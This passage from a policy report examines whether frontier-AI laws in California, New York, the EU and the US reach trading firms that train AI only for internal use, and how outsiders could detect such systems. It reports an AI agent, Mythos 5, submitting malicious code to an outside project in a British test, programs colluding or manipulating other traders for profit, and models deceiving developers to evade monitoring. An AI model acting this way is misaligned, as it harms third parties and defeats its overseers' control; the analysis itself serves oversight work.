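The record-keeping rules leave a similar gap. A broker must be able to recover the original version of a trading record that someone has changed. But according to Ren and colleagues, it is unsettled whether an agent's instructions, memory and reasoning count as records that a firm must keep. A firm could therefore save every order for years but delete the only evidence of what its research agent did.

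None of the five would clearly require a proprietary trading firm to test a coding agent for conduct like Mythos 5's, keep a full log of its actions, or report an attack to a financial regulator. Laws against hacking still apply, but they also generally depend on what a person knew or intended, and they help only after someone has discovered the intrusion and traced it to the firm.

### Would a firm stop its own system?

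One objection to the collusion experiments is that real markets have many more participants. If a third firm joins the earlier example and all three compete, each makes about $133. If two hold back together while the third adjusts its order to suit itself, the two make only $118 each and the third makes $236. A pair that secretly held back would therefore lose profit to any alert rival. Tran and Yu also acknowledge that their market leaves out order books, multiple assets and traders with different time horizons.

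This is a good reason to doubt that two programs could quietly control a busy market. It is less reassuring in thinly traded markets, where only a few firms have good information, or if nearly every program has the same bias. Firms could give their programs the same bias without any contact, by training them in similar ways or renting the same model.

A second objection is that trading firms watch their systems closely and will stop one that loses money. A real firm would soon have stopped the Alpha Arena models that lost money. Trading firms also have an unusually strong reason to monitor data leaving their networks, because a stolen strategy can cost them a lot of money. AISI caught Mythos 5 through this kind of monitoring. A firm whose agent attacked another company would risk lawsuits and damage to its reputation, so it would probably shut the agent down once it knew.

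Both kinds of protection are weakest when misconduct makes money. A program that earned 50% more by manipulating another trader, or an eighth more by holding back, would not trigger a loss report. Staff would be more likely to give such a program extra capital. If an agent harmed someone outside the firm, as Mythos 5 tried to do, the firm's accounts might show only a research task completed on time.

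## Do AI laws apply to a firm that releases nothing?

California and New York regulate companies that train very large AI models, whether or not the companies release them. Either state's law could apply to a trading firm that trained a general enough model with enough computing power. Whether the European Union's AI Act applies depends much more on whether a model reaches the market. American federal policy on frontier models is mostly voluntary.

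To compare these rules, imagine a proprietary trading firm in New York with offices in California and Amsterdam. Its revenue is $20 billion a year, about half of what Jane Street took in from trading in 2025. It has two AI models, which only its own staff use. The firm trained one from scratch to predict prices, using 3×10^26 operations, which 50,000 modern chips could perform within 90 days by the earlier estimate. The other is a general agent that writes software and runs experiments. The firm made it by downloading an open-weight model and training it further.

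### California's definitions

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning those who have trained a frontier model or started to. Three definitions decide most of the imagined firm's case. They appear in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI policy:

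- A foundation model is an AI model that meets three conditions: its training data are broad, it is "designed for generality of output", and people can adapt it to many different tasks.
- A frontier model is a foundation model trained with computing power "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations".
- A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had "annual gross revenues in excess of five hundred million dollars" in the previous calendar year.

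The imagined firm's revenue is 40 times the limit. The law counts revenue from any business, including trading.

The price predictor used three times the threshold amount of computing power, but it probably falls outside the law because its output is too narrow for a foundation model. Its data could well be broad, with orders from dozens of exchanges and perhaps news and satellite images, but it only estimates what assets are worth. A regulator could reply that the model covers thousands of securities and that the firm could adapt it to forecast trading volume or volatility, although those are still market forecasts. Researchers also already call similar models of market data "foundation models". The case for including the predictor would be stronger if the firm had built it from a language model.

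If the predictor is not a foundation model, training it with a thousand times as many operations would not make the firm a frontier developer. This is reasonable for a model that can only forecast prices, since it could not write malicious code or help someone make a weapon. The word "designed" causes difficulty because it refers to the developer's purpose. A firm might train a forecaster on huge amounts of text, find that the model had learned to do much more than forecast, and argue that it never designed the model to be general.

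### Whose computing power counts?

The agent is clearly a foundation model, but it may not make the firm a frontier developer. SB 53 counts the computing power used in both the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". But it defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold.

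Suppose another company trained the open-weight model with 1.2×10^26 operations, and the imagined firm added 5×10^24. The total is 1.25×10^26, so the agent appears to be a frontier model. The firm is a frontier developer if it must count the original training, but not if it counts only its own work, which is a twentieth of the threshold. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) also reads the threshold as including both the original training and later changes, but that reading doesn't settle whether a firm must count training that another company did.

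The answer is clear for a smaller open-weight model such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3.3×10^24 operations to train. A firm could add 20 times as much training and stay below 10^26 operations on either reading.

SB 53 also does not specify where a developer must train or use a model for the law to apply, so the firm could argue that California has no authority over models it trains and runs in New York. That argument would be harder to defend if its Californian staff used the models.

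### Duties that do not depend on a release

If the firm is a large frontier developer, most of its duties apply even if it releases nothing. It must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The framework must cover decisions to use a model extensively inside the firm, the security of unreleased weights, and the risk that a model will get around the firm's oversight. The firm may remove trade secrets from the published version, but it must generally describe what kind of information it removed and why.

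The firm must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the firm specifies. These summaries are confidential. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Lawmakers also dropped a plan for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

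The main duty that depends on a release is the transparency report. A developer must publish one before or when it makes a new frontier model available to a third party. The report covers the model's intended uses and restrictions, and a large developer must add summaries of its risk assessments. The imagined firm would never have to publish this report. But the law does not define "third party", so it is unclear whether giving the model to a subsidiary in Amsterdam would count as a release.

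Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. The imagined firm takes in that much revenue every 26 minutes. The firm might worry more about a public lawsuit, which would reveal that it had trained a frontier model.

### What the firm would have to report

A frontier developer of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law lists four kinds of incident:

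- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded its developer's or user's control, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be a serious crime, such as theft or extortion.

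These definitions leave out much of what could go wrong at a trading firm. Suppose the firm's agent did what Claude Mythos 5 did in the British test and submitted malicious code to an outsider's software project. If someone caught the code before it caused harm, the firm would probably have nothing to report. The agent would have deceived the project's maintainer, but the law covers deception of the developer, which here is the firm. The firm would have to report this if the agent had also hidden its actions from the firm's monitors and materially increased a catastrophic risk.

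Market losses mostly fall outside the law too, because a fall in the value of equity does not count as property damage. If an agent broke into an exchange's computers and shares lost $5 billion in value, the cost of repairing the computers would count towards the $1 billion, but the fall in share value would not. The exclusion mentions only equity, so it is less clear whether losses on bonds or futures count. Whatever the losses, an agent that caused a crash through ordinary orders would not have done anything on the list unless it had escaped control or its trading amounted to theft.

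### Who could warn the authorities

SB 53 protects employees who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. A frontier developer cannot punish them or use a contract to silence them. A large frontier developer must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation. These rules could matter at firms that rely heavily on confidentiality agreements.

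The new whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. AI laboratories employ people to do this, but a trading firm may have few or none. A programmer who noticed the agent attacking another company might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report legal violations. Lawmakers also removed contractors from the new protection. But it does cover dangers from all of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

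### New York's register

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. The amendment adopted California's thresholds for computing power and revenue, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The two states' laws also define a foundation model the same way, so New York's probably doesn't cover the price predictor either, and whether it covers the agent is just as uncertain.

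The firm could not easily argue that New York lacks authority over it. The amendment to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". Like California's law, it requires a published framework, summaries of risks from internal use, and a transparency report when a model is released. New York's law is stricter on most points where the two differ.

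| Requirement | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines that one occurred or has facts to support a reasonable belief |
| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Every three months, or a reasonable schedule the developer specifies | Every three months, or a reasonable schedule the state agrees to |
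| Registration | None | Large frontier developers must file a statement |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | None |
| Maximum penalty in a lawsuit | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

Registration is the most important difference for a secretive firm. A large frontier developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a statement, so training one for internal use is enough to trigger the requirement. The registration section of the act, the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), requires a private company to name everyone who owns 5% or more of it or did so in the previous five years. The state will publish a list of registered developers.

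A firm that fails to register may have to pay $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus its share of the cost of running the scheme. The attorney general can also sue. These sums are small beside $20 billion, but a firm that ignored the law would risk exposure each time an employee left.

The office that will run the scheme is part of New York's Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator. It made its first full-time hire only in September 2026, Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. The office opened its registration website on 10 November, and a week later the attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit that was still hiring, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

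The office is part of a regulator that already supervises financial companies, which could help it oversee trading firms. It can share reports with other government bodies, which could include the SEC or CFTC, and write rules requiring more information. But the act does not require a cloud company or chip supplier to tell the state that a customer may have trained a frontier model. A new office with few staff will depend mainly on firms to report themselves.

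Illinois followed with a similar law in July 2026, according to Dougherty (2026) in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. The Illinois law adds the independent audits that California gave up. Edinger (2026) reports in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* that outside auditors must review developers' safety practices every year.

### The European Union

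The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has separate rules for AI systems and general-purpose AI models. The act can cover a system that a company builds and uses only internally, because "putting it into service" includes a company's own use. The rules for models apply to companies that "place" a general-purpose model on the EU market. This means supplying it there for the first time as part of a commercial activity, whether paid or free, and wherever the company is based. On an ordinary reading, a firm that builds a model and keeps it to itself has not placed it on the market.

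The rules for systems would add little here. The heaviest duties apply to a list of high-risk uses, such as judging whether a person should get credit, and trading is not on it. But if the firm's agent began to evaluate the performance of staff in Amsterdam, that use would normally count as high-risk.

The act also has two exemptions for research. The first covers systems and models built and used solely for scientific research and development, so the firm could not rely on it for a model that helps it make money from trading. The second covers research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or a system goes into service. It could exempt the firm's experiments for a long time, but not a system in everyday use.

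Recital 97, part of the act's introductory explanation, excludes a company's own model from the duties if the company uses it for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A proprietary firm trading its owners' money has a good claim to this exclusion. A hedge fund manager has a weaker one, because managing clients' money is a service and a model that chooses their investments could be essential to it. A market maker might be somewhere in between, since other traders rely on its prices.

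But the same recital adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The recital could mean that a firm loses the exclusion for internal use once its model passes that threshold, or only that the strictest duties apply to every such model that reaches the market. A recital helps courts interpret a law but cannot create a duty that the law's articles do not contain, which gives considerable support to the second, narrower reading.

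The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 make the imagined firm's case easier. They treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. They exclude models with a narrow purpose, such as playing chess or forecasting the weather, even if their training exceeds that threshold. The firm's price predictor is much closer to a weather model than to a chatbot.

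The Commission's guidelines suggest that a company that adapts a model becomes its new provider if the changes use more than a third of the original training compute. A third of 1.2×10^26 is 4×10^25, and the imagined firm used only an eighth of that, so it would probably have no duties as the agent's provider even if it later released the agent. The guidelines do not bind courts, but they show how the Commission, which enforces these rules, intends to apply them. A firm that trained a large general model itself could not use the one-third rule, and its position would depend on how a court read recital 97.

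### Federal policy in the United States

In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to collect information about large computing clusters. The order, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covered any company, individual or other organisation that acquired, developed or possessed such a cluster. They would have had to report the cluster's location and computing power, whatever the chips were for.

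The initial threshold was 10^20 operations a second at a single data centre with fast connections between its machines. At 2.5×10^15 operations a second for each GPU, that is 40,000 GPUs. Running at 40% of full speed, such a site could perform 10^26 operations in about a month. Jane Street's Texas site, with 4,032 GPUs, would have reached about a tenth of the threshold. The larger data centre the firm is planning, which could run 55,000 to 110,000 GPUs, would have exceeded it.

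The order would have revealed less about rented chips. If a trading firm rented 50,000 GPUs from a cloud company, the cloud company would have had to report the cluster. The order would also have required reports on foreign customers who rented computing power to train large models, but not on American ones.

Developers of "dual-use foundation models", meaning broad models that could pose serious risks to security, would also have had to report their training plans and safety tests. This definition would probably have excluded the price predictor. But the order's temporary threshold applied to "any model" trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the Commerce Department might have asked about it anyway. Donald Trump cancelled the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, CGTN reported.

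In June 2026 Trump signed an order after concern about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. According to CGTN, an early draft allowed up to 90 days, while technology companies wanted 14. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

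The June order uses a better measure of danger than computing power. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The imagined firm's agent could meet that standard even though the firm added little training. But the firm would have to volunteer the agent for testing, and because it plans no release, it has no launch date to prompt it to volunteer.

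One part of the order could apply to the firm without its consent. It directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers, including through agents that unlawfully obtain data. This would cover an agent that stole unpublished figures from a data supplier, if prosecutors learned of the theft and could prove intent.

The government did not publish the details of the voluntary scheme. On 9 September 2026, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and 27 other organisations asked it to publish them, noting that Congress was still considering how to regulate frontier AI. The White House then chose another voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.

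Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. None is a trading firm. Nvidia mainly sells chips, so a company does not have to be an AI laboratory to take part, but trading firms are not obliged to join.

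Federal policy could also weaken the state laws. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* describes a December 2025 order on replacing state AI laws with federal policy. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. If Congress blocked state rules and passed a law covering only companies that release models to the public, the imagined firm might no longer have to report on internal use to anyone.

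### Why compute thresholds are weakening

Lawmakers had good reasons to use training compute. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and a high threshold spares small companies. It also used to be a fair guide to which models were most capable.

Compute has become a much less reliable guide to a model's capability. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. Under California's definition, a model below that figure is not a frontier model, however capable it is. The law may still cover its developer because of another, larger model, but it only encourages the developer to report incidents involving the smaller one.

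Better training methods explain much of the change. If they reduce the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of g each year, then after t years a developer needs

C(t) = C(0) / g^t

operations to match a model that once took C(0). Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that g is about 6. At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations when California passed its law would take about 1.7×10^25 a year later and 2.8×10^24 after two years. The second figure is less than DeepSeek used for V3. The estimate is an average and may not hold for every ability or every developer, but even a much slower rate would soon leave a fixed threshold out of date.

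The thresholds can also be hard to check from outside. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the computing power behind Claude models had typically been too high, even though many people study Anthropic closely. Outsiders know far less about how a trading firm divides its chips among training runs. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, and it must consider whether outsiders could verify that a developer meets them.

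The imagined firm shows both weaknesses of a compute threshold. Its price predictor used three times the limit in training but can probably do little besides forecast. Its agent could be far more dangerous, yet the firm's own training of it used only a twentieth of the limit. A revenue test would not separate the two models, because the same rich firm owns both.

The table shows how each policy applies to the two models, assuming the agent's original developer used 1.2×10^26 operations. Question marks indicate uncertain readings.

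| Law or policy | Trigger | Price predictor | Adapted agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Training a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | Probably outside, because its output is narrow (?) | Inside if the original training counts, outside if only the firm's own does (?) |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Probably outside (?) | As in California (?) |
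| EU AI Act, rules for models | Placing a general-purpose model on the EU market | Outside | Probably outside, because the firm added little training and released nothing (?) |
| 2023 executive order, cancelled in 2025 | Possessing a very large cluster, or developing a dual-use foundation model | No duty now; the firm would have had to report a large enough cluster | No duty now; it might have had to report the model (?) |
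| June 2026 executive order | A developer volunteers a model with strong hacking abilities | Outside | Could qualify, but only if the firm volunteers it |
| September 2026 Accord | A company agrees to take part | Outside | Outside |

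## What signs could outsiders see?

State laws on frontier models depend mainly on self-reporting by firms. If a trading firm did not disclose a highly capable AI system, outsiders would have to infer its existence from the firm's data centres, staff or profits. Data centres are the earliest of these signs, because a firm has to build or rent one before it can train a large model. Profits come much later and have more possible explanations.

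### Finding the data centres

The research group Epoch AI keeps a public database of large AI data centres. According to the group's *Methodology*, its staff start with news reports, company announcements and satellite images. They look in the images for cooling fans, backup generators and an electrical substation. They estimate the site's power from the number and size of the fans, then use that figure to estimate its computing capacity. Images of cleared land can reveal a new site many months before any chips run there.

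On 3 December 2026, Epoch estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing power, though the true share could be from 30% to 79%. In November 2025 the estimate was 15%, according to 404 Media. Sites below 100 megawatts are the most likely to be missing.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Much smaller sites look like ordinary buildings, and a one-megawatt site uses the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis, in which an image classifier found every larger site and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

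A satellite search could miss Jane Street's 4,032 GPUs in Texas, which would need about 7 megawatts by SemiAnalysis's ratio of 200 megawatts for 110,000 GB200 chips. Outsiders know about the site because Jane Street published a description of it. The firm's planned data centre would be at least ten times the minimum size that a satellite search can detect. Hudson River Trading's fjord-cooled site inside a Norwegian mountain could be harder to find.

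An electricity company can detect far smaller loads. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100s and their cooling would use about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes. They would also use it steadily, day and night. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only six had such steady use. Utilities already find hidden loads by monitoring the grid. British Columbia's power company compared readings from different points on the grid to locate cannabis growers who were stealing electricity, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

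Parshall wants to find chips hidden from an international treaty. A trading firm has no such reason to hide its data centre from the electricity company, which probably already knows about the site but not what the chips are computing.

### Finding the customer

Even when Epoch understands a site well, it sometimes cannot tell who uses the chips, because rental agreements are often secret. Suppliers reveal some of these users when they announce large contracts, as CoreWeave did with Jane Street's. The trading firm DRW does not disclose how many GPUs it has, but McMurray found that the cloud company QumulusAI had announced a deal in August 2026 to provide DRW with its own cluster.

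A supplier can also announce a contract without naming the customer. Digi.no's *Gigantkontrakt for KI-datasenter* (2026) reports that Tydal Data Center in Norway disclosed a 16-year deal worth 55 billion kroner with a "leading American AI laboratory". A trading firm could ask for the same anonymity.

Public information about chip sales is also incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, about 3.4 million belong to owners outside China, including small known companies and unidentified owners. A trading firm with 50,000 chips would hold only 1.5% of those 3.4 million. Chip makers and their distributors know more about who bought what, but they have commercial reasons to keep it confidential.

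### What are the chips doing?

By the earlier estimate, Jane Street's Texas site could perform about 3×10^25 operations in 90 days. That is enough to train nine general models like DeepSeek-V3, or to train the largest M3 price model about 125,000 times. Outsiders would see the same building, power connection and chip order in either case.

A fast power meter could slightly narrow down what a data centre is being used for. When many chips train one model, they calculate together, pause to exchange results and start again, about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham looked for this rhythm in simulated power readings from a whole data centre (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026). When the operator did not try to hide the training, their method detected at least 96% of training runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

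A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a site with no large training run would set off about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues also tested a method that combines a whole day's readings, and it raised only three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days.

But training a price model can produce the same rhythm on the meter as training a language model. Running a finished model over a large batch of data may look similar, and trading firms do this when they test models on past prices. The method still needs testing at a real data centre, and an outsider would need permission to install the meter.

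An adapted agent would be even harder to notice. Sixteen of the chips that DeepSeek used could repeat the final stage of V3's training in 13 days. Any large trading firm could fit that into its normal work without ordering more chips.

### Hiring and departures

Trading firms and AI laboratories regularly recruit from each other. Former Google DeepMind scientists have joined Jump Trading and Citadel Securities, while several Hudson River Trading employees have left for OpenAI, according to Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds expand AI research investment amid intensifying talent war*. Some firms also pay for university research. Qube Research & Technologies sponsors more than 70 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers. A firm would have good reason to do all this even if it only wanted better price forecasts.

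A recruit's previous employer can also mislead. Hedgeweek's *Hudson River Trading hires former D.E. Shaw researcher from OpenAI* reports that Anthony Forte, whom Hudson River Trading hired in November 2026, is a mechanical engineer who joined its hardware team. Knowing only that he came from OpenAI, an outsider might think the firm wanted to build language models.

Conference sponsorship is even weaker evidence. Ten of the 16 top-level sponsors listed by ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, are trading firms or hedge fund managers. Jane Street uses its sponsor description to recruit from industry and academia. At least six of the ten were also top-level sponsors the year before, according to ICML (2025).

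Job advertisements are more useful because they describe the work. Hudson River Trading's advertisement for an *AI Researcher* described building "foundation models for markets" and said the team's models drive a significant fraction of the firm's trading. This suggests that the models predict prices. Outsiders would have more reason to ask questions if a trading firm started advertising for people to train general agents or prepare huge collections of text.

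But a firm can recruit quietly. In *Electronic trading giant Optiver is building out a new AI Lab*, eFinancialCareers could not establish the size of Optiver's Shanghai lab or exactly when the firm founded it. eFinancialCareers also reports that Prometheus, a secretive AI company, has hundreds of staff, but fewer than 80 people on LinkedIn say they are associated with it.

Former employees know much more than any advertisement reveals. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) lists whistleblowers, accidental leaks and official interviews as ways to check for secret AI projects, and rates them as highly feasible. eFinancialCareers reports that LinkedIn profiles suggest more than 150 people moved from hedge funds and trading firms to Anthropic or OpenAI within a year. They could compare their old firm's system with the best ones elsewhere,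 though confidentiality agreements might stop them from describing it.

Staff who leave trading firms for AI laboratories are unlikely to face the kind of lawsuit that exposed Jane Street's Indian options strategy. Trading firms occasionally sue staff who join rivals, but AI laboratories don't compete with them directly, and California largely bans non-compete agreements, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). Lawsuits may therefore reveal less about the firms' secret AI work than about their trading strategies.

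### How long does it take to recognise skill?

Either a highly capable system or luck might make a trading firm unusually profitable. The Sharpe ratio helps distinguish between them. It is a fund's average annual return above what cash would have earned, divided by the volatility of its returns (how much they typically vary from year to year). A fund that beats cash by an average of 10 percentage points a year with a volatility of 10% has a Sharpe ratio of 1.

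Luck averages out slowly. If each year's result is independent and the volatility is σ, the average over T years has a standard error (its typical error from chance) of σ/√T. The true average excess return is S × σ. Dividing one by the other gives

S × σ / (σ/√T) = S√T.

For an average three standard errors above zero, a common and fairly strict test, S√T must equal 3. The record must therefore last about

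T = (3/S)² years.

| Sharpe ratio | Record needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36 years |
| 1 | 9 years |
| 2 | 2 years and 3 months |
| 3 | 1 year |
| 6 | 3 months |

The test is less reliable in other cases. A fund that sells insurance against market crashes can look brilliant for years and then lose everything in a day, because its returns in ordinary years are a poor guide to its losses in a crash. Outsiders also tend to look only at successful funds. Among 10,000 funds with no skill, about 13 would pass the test by luck.

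It takes even longer to notice that a good firm has become better. Suppose a new AI system raises a firm's Sharpe ratio from 2 to 3. Even an outsider who knew the old ratio exactly would need nine years of results to confirm the increase of 1. The firm's own staff could find out much sooner by comparing the system's forecasts with the old ones.

Outsiders may learn a proprietary trading firm's revenue, but rarely its daily returns or how much capital it put at risk. Jane Street's trading revenue more than doubled in the first quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, according to 杨. A better AI model could have contributed, but gains on the firm's stakes in private companies also lifted its profit that quarter.

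### Skill does not reveal its source

Renaissance's Medallion Fund has one of the best investment records in history. In *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), the journalist Gregory Zuckerman put its average annual return from 1988 to 2018 at about 66% before fees and 39% after. Even a Sharpe ratio of 2, sustained for three decades, would be far more than enough to rule out luck.

Outsiders know roughly how Medallion works. They have never learned which price patterns it uses or how it combines them, even though competitors have had every reason to find out. They could infer from its profits that it had a valuable method, but they could learn almost nothing from them about what the method was.

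Medallion is also a reason not to treat high profits alone as a sign of advanced AI. It earned most of its returns when no general AI system existed, so talented people with narrow models must have produced them.

Successful funds also mix human and machine skill. Citadel's Tactical Trading fund, which combines quantitative methods with research on individual companies, has returned about 20% a year since 2008, according to Hedgeweek's *Citadel targets AI researchers in quant team expansion push*. If cash earned 2% a year and the fund's volatility was 10%, its Sharpe ratio was 1.8, and it would have passed the test in less than three years. But even with 18 years of returns, an outsider could not work out how much of the performance came from the software.

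### From a 0.1% chance to a 1% chance

Suppose one trading firm in 1,000 has a highly capable autonomous system. Suppose also that half of the firms with such a system show a certain pattern of steady, unusually high profits, compared with 5% of other firms. The pattern is then ten times likelier at a firm with the system. When an outsider sees it, the probability that the firm has such a system is

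(0.001 × 0.5) / (0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.0099,

or about 1%. Of the 999 firms without a system, about 50 would show the same pattern because of good traders, fast connections, heavy risk-taking, manipulation or luck. An investigator who went through them all would mostly find those explanations.

Additional independent signs can raise the probability quickly. A second sign that is also ten times likelier at a firm building advanced AI than at one that isn't would raise it from about 1% to 9%, and a third would raise it to 50%. But the outward signs of AI at trading firms are closely linked, because a firm that earns more can buy more chips, hire more researchers and sponsor more conferences, whatever it is building. An outsider who treats these as three independent signs will get a probability that is much too high.

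The starting figure of one in 1,000 is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If one firm in 50 had such a system, the profit pattern alone would raise the probability to 17%.

### Which signs could justify an inquiry?

The evidence needed to justify an inquiry depends on what the inquiry would involve. A confidential letter asking what a firm trains imposes little burden, so a small chance of serious danger could justify it. A demand to inspect the firm's models would need much stronger evidence.

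| Sign | Who can see it | When it appears | Other explanations | Would it justify an inquiry? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large data centre or cloud contract | The supplier and utility; often the public | Usually before training | Price models, simulations | Yes, a question about its use |
| Training rhythm in the power supply | Someone with a fast meter at the site | Within minutes of the start | Training a price model; batch processing | Only if the firm had denied training large models |
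| AI hires and conference sponsorship | The public | Any time | Ordinary competition for staff | No |
| Recruitment to train general agents | The public | Usually before the system exists | Programming and research tools | Yes, a question, especially at a firm with many chips |
| Unusual profit | The firm's investors and lenders; sometimes the public | Often years later | Skill, risk, manipulation, luck | Not about AI, though it may justify a market-abuse inquiry |
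| A detailed account from an employee | Whoever the employee tells | Any time, possibly years late | A mistake or a grudge | Yes, including a request for records |
| A cyberattack traced to the firm | The victim and investigators | After the attack | A human hacker, or an outsider using the firm's computers | Yes, including a request for records |

An employee's account is the most useful of these signs because employees can say whether a system is a general agent or a price model, and investigators can check what they say against particular files and experiments. It is also useful whatever the project's size, since a small team that adapted an open-weight model might give outsiders no other clue until its agent harmed someone.

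## What oversight would fit these firms?

Asking a trading firm in a confidential letter what AI models it trains would take very little effort, but nobody clearly has the job of doing it. Financial supervisors can question these firms, yet they ask mainly about markets. The new state AI offices depend on firms to report themselves. Most proposals for closing this gap come from people thinking about AI laboratories, so some fit trading firms badly.

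### What financial authorities say about AI

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities. In June 2026, its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) proposed 12 practices for financial institutions of every type. The practices include judging how important and risky each use of AI is and matching human oversight to a system's autonomy. The FSB issued the guidance in October, according to Lai's *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption* (2026). The FSB names systematic trading firms among the early adopters of machine learning.

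The practices are voluntary, and the FSB calls them a "menu". Orrick (2026), a law firm, notes that the FSB did not develop them to address risks from frontier models, though some would help.

Andrew Bailey, chair of the FSB and governor of the Bank of England, went further in August 2026. In *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026), he warned that frontier models could change "the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk", as quoted in Euronews' *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns* (2026), and he wanted their safe release and deployment to be a global priority. He also wrote that many jurisdictions have no procedures for managing how companies develop, release and deploy such models, according to Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20*. PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier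 AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability* describes the letter as a call for controls on developers, because of risks to the wider economy as well as to finance.

Bailey's letter comes closer than the other statements to addressing AI risk beyond finance. As reported, though, it describes AI as a danger that reaches financial firms from outside, whereas a trading firm that built a dangerous system would be both an AI developer and a financial firm.

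Other authorities have kept to markets and the firms in them:

- IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, extended its 2025 report to generative and agentic AI. It found gaps in governance but proposed no detailed controls, according to Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*.
- FINRA and Canada's financial supervisor, OSFI, have joined the FSB in calling AI a threat to financial stability. Randall (2026), in *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets*, lists their concerns as high share valuations, borrowing by small investors and cyberattacks.
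- In November 2026 the FSB made AI a priority for 2027. It was worried about the debt that pays for AI investment, according to 日本時事新聞's *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念 2027年はAI・ステーブルコインを優先* (2026).
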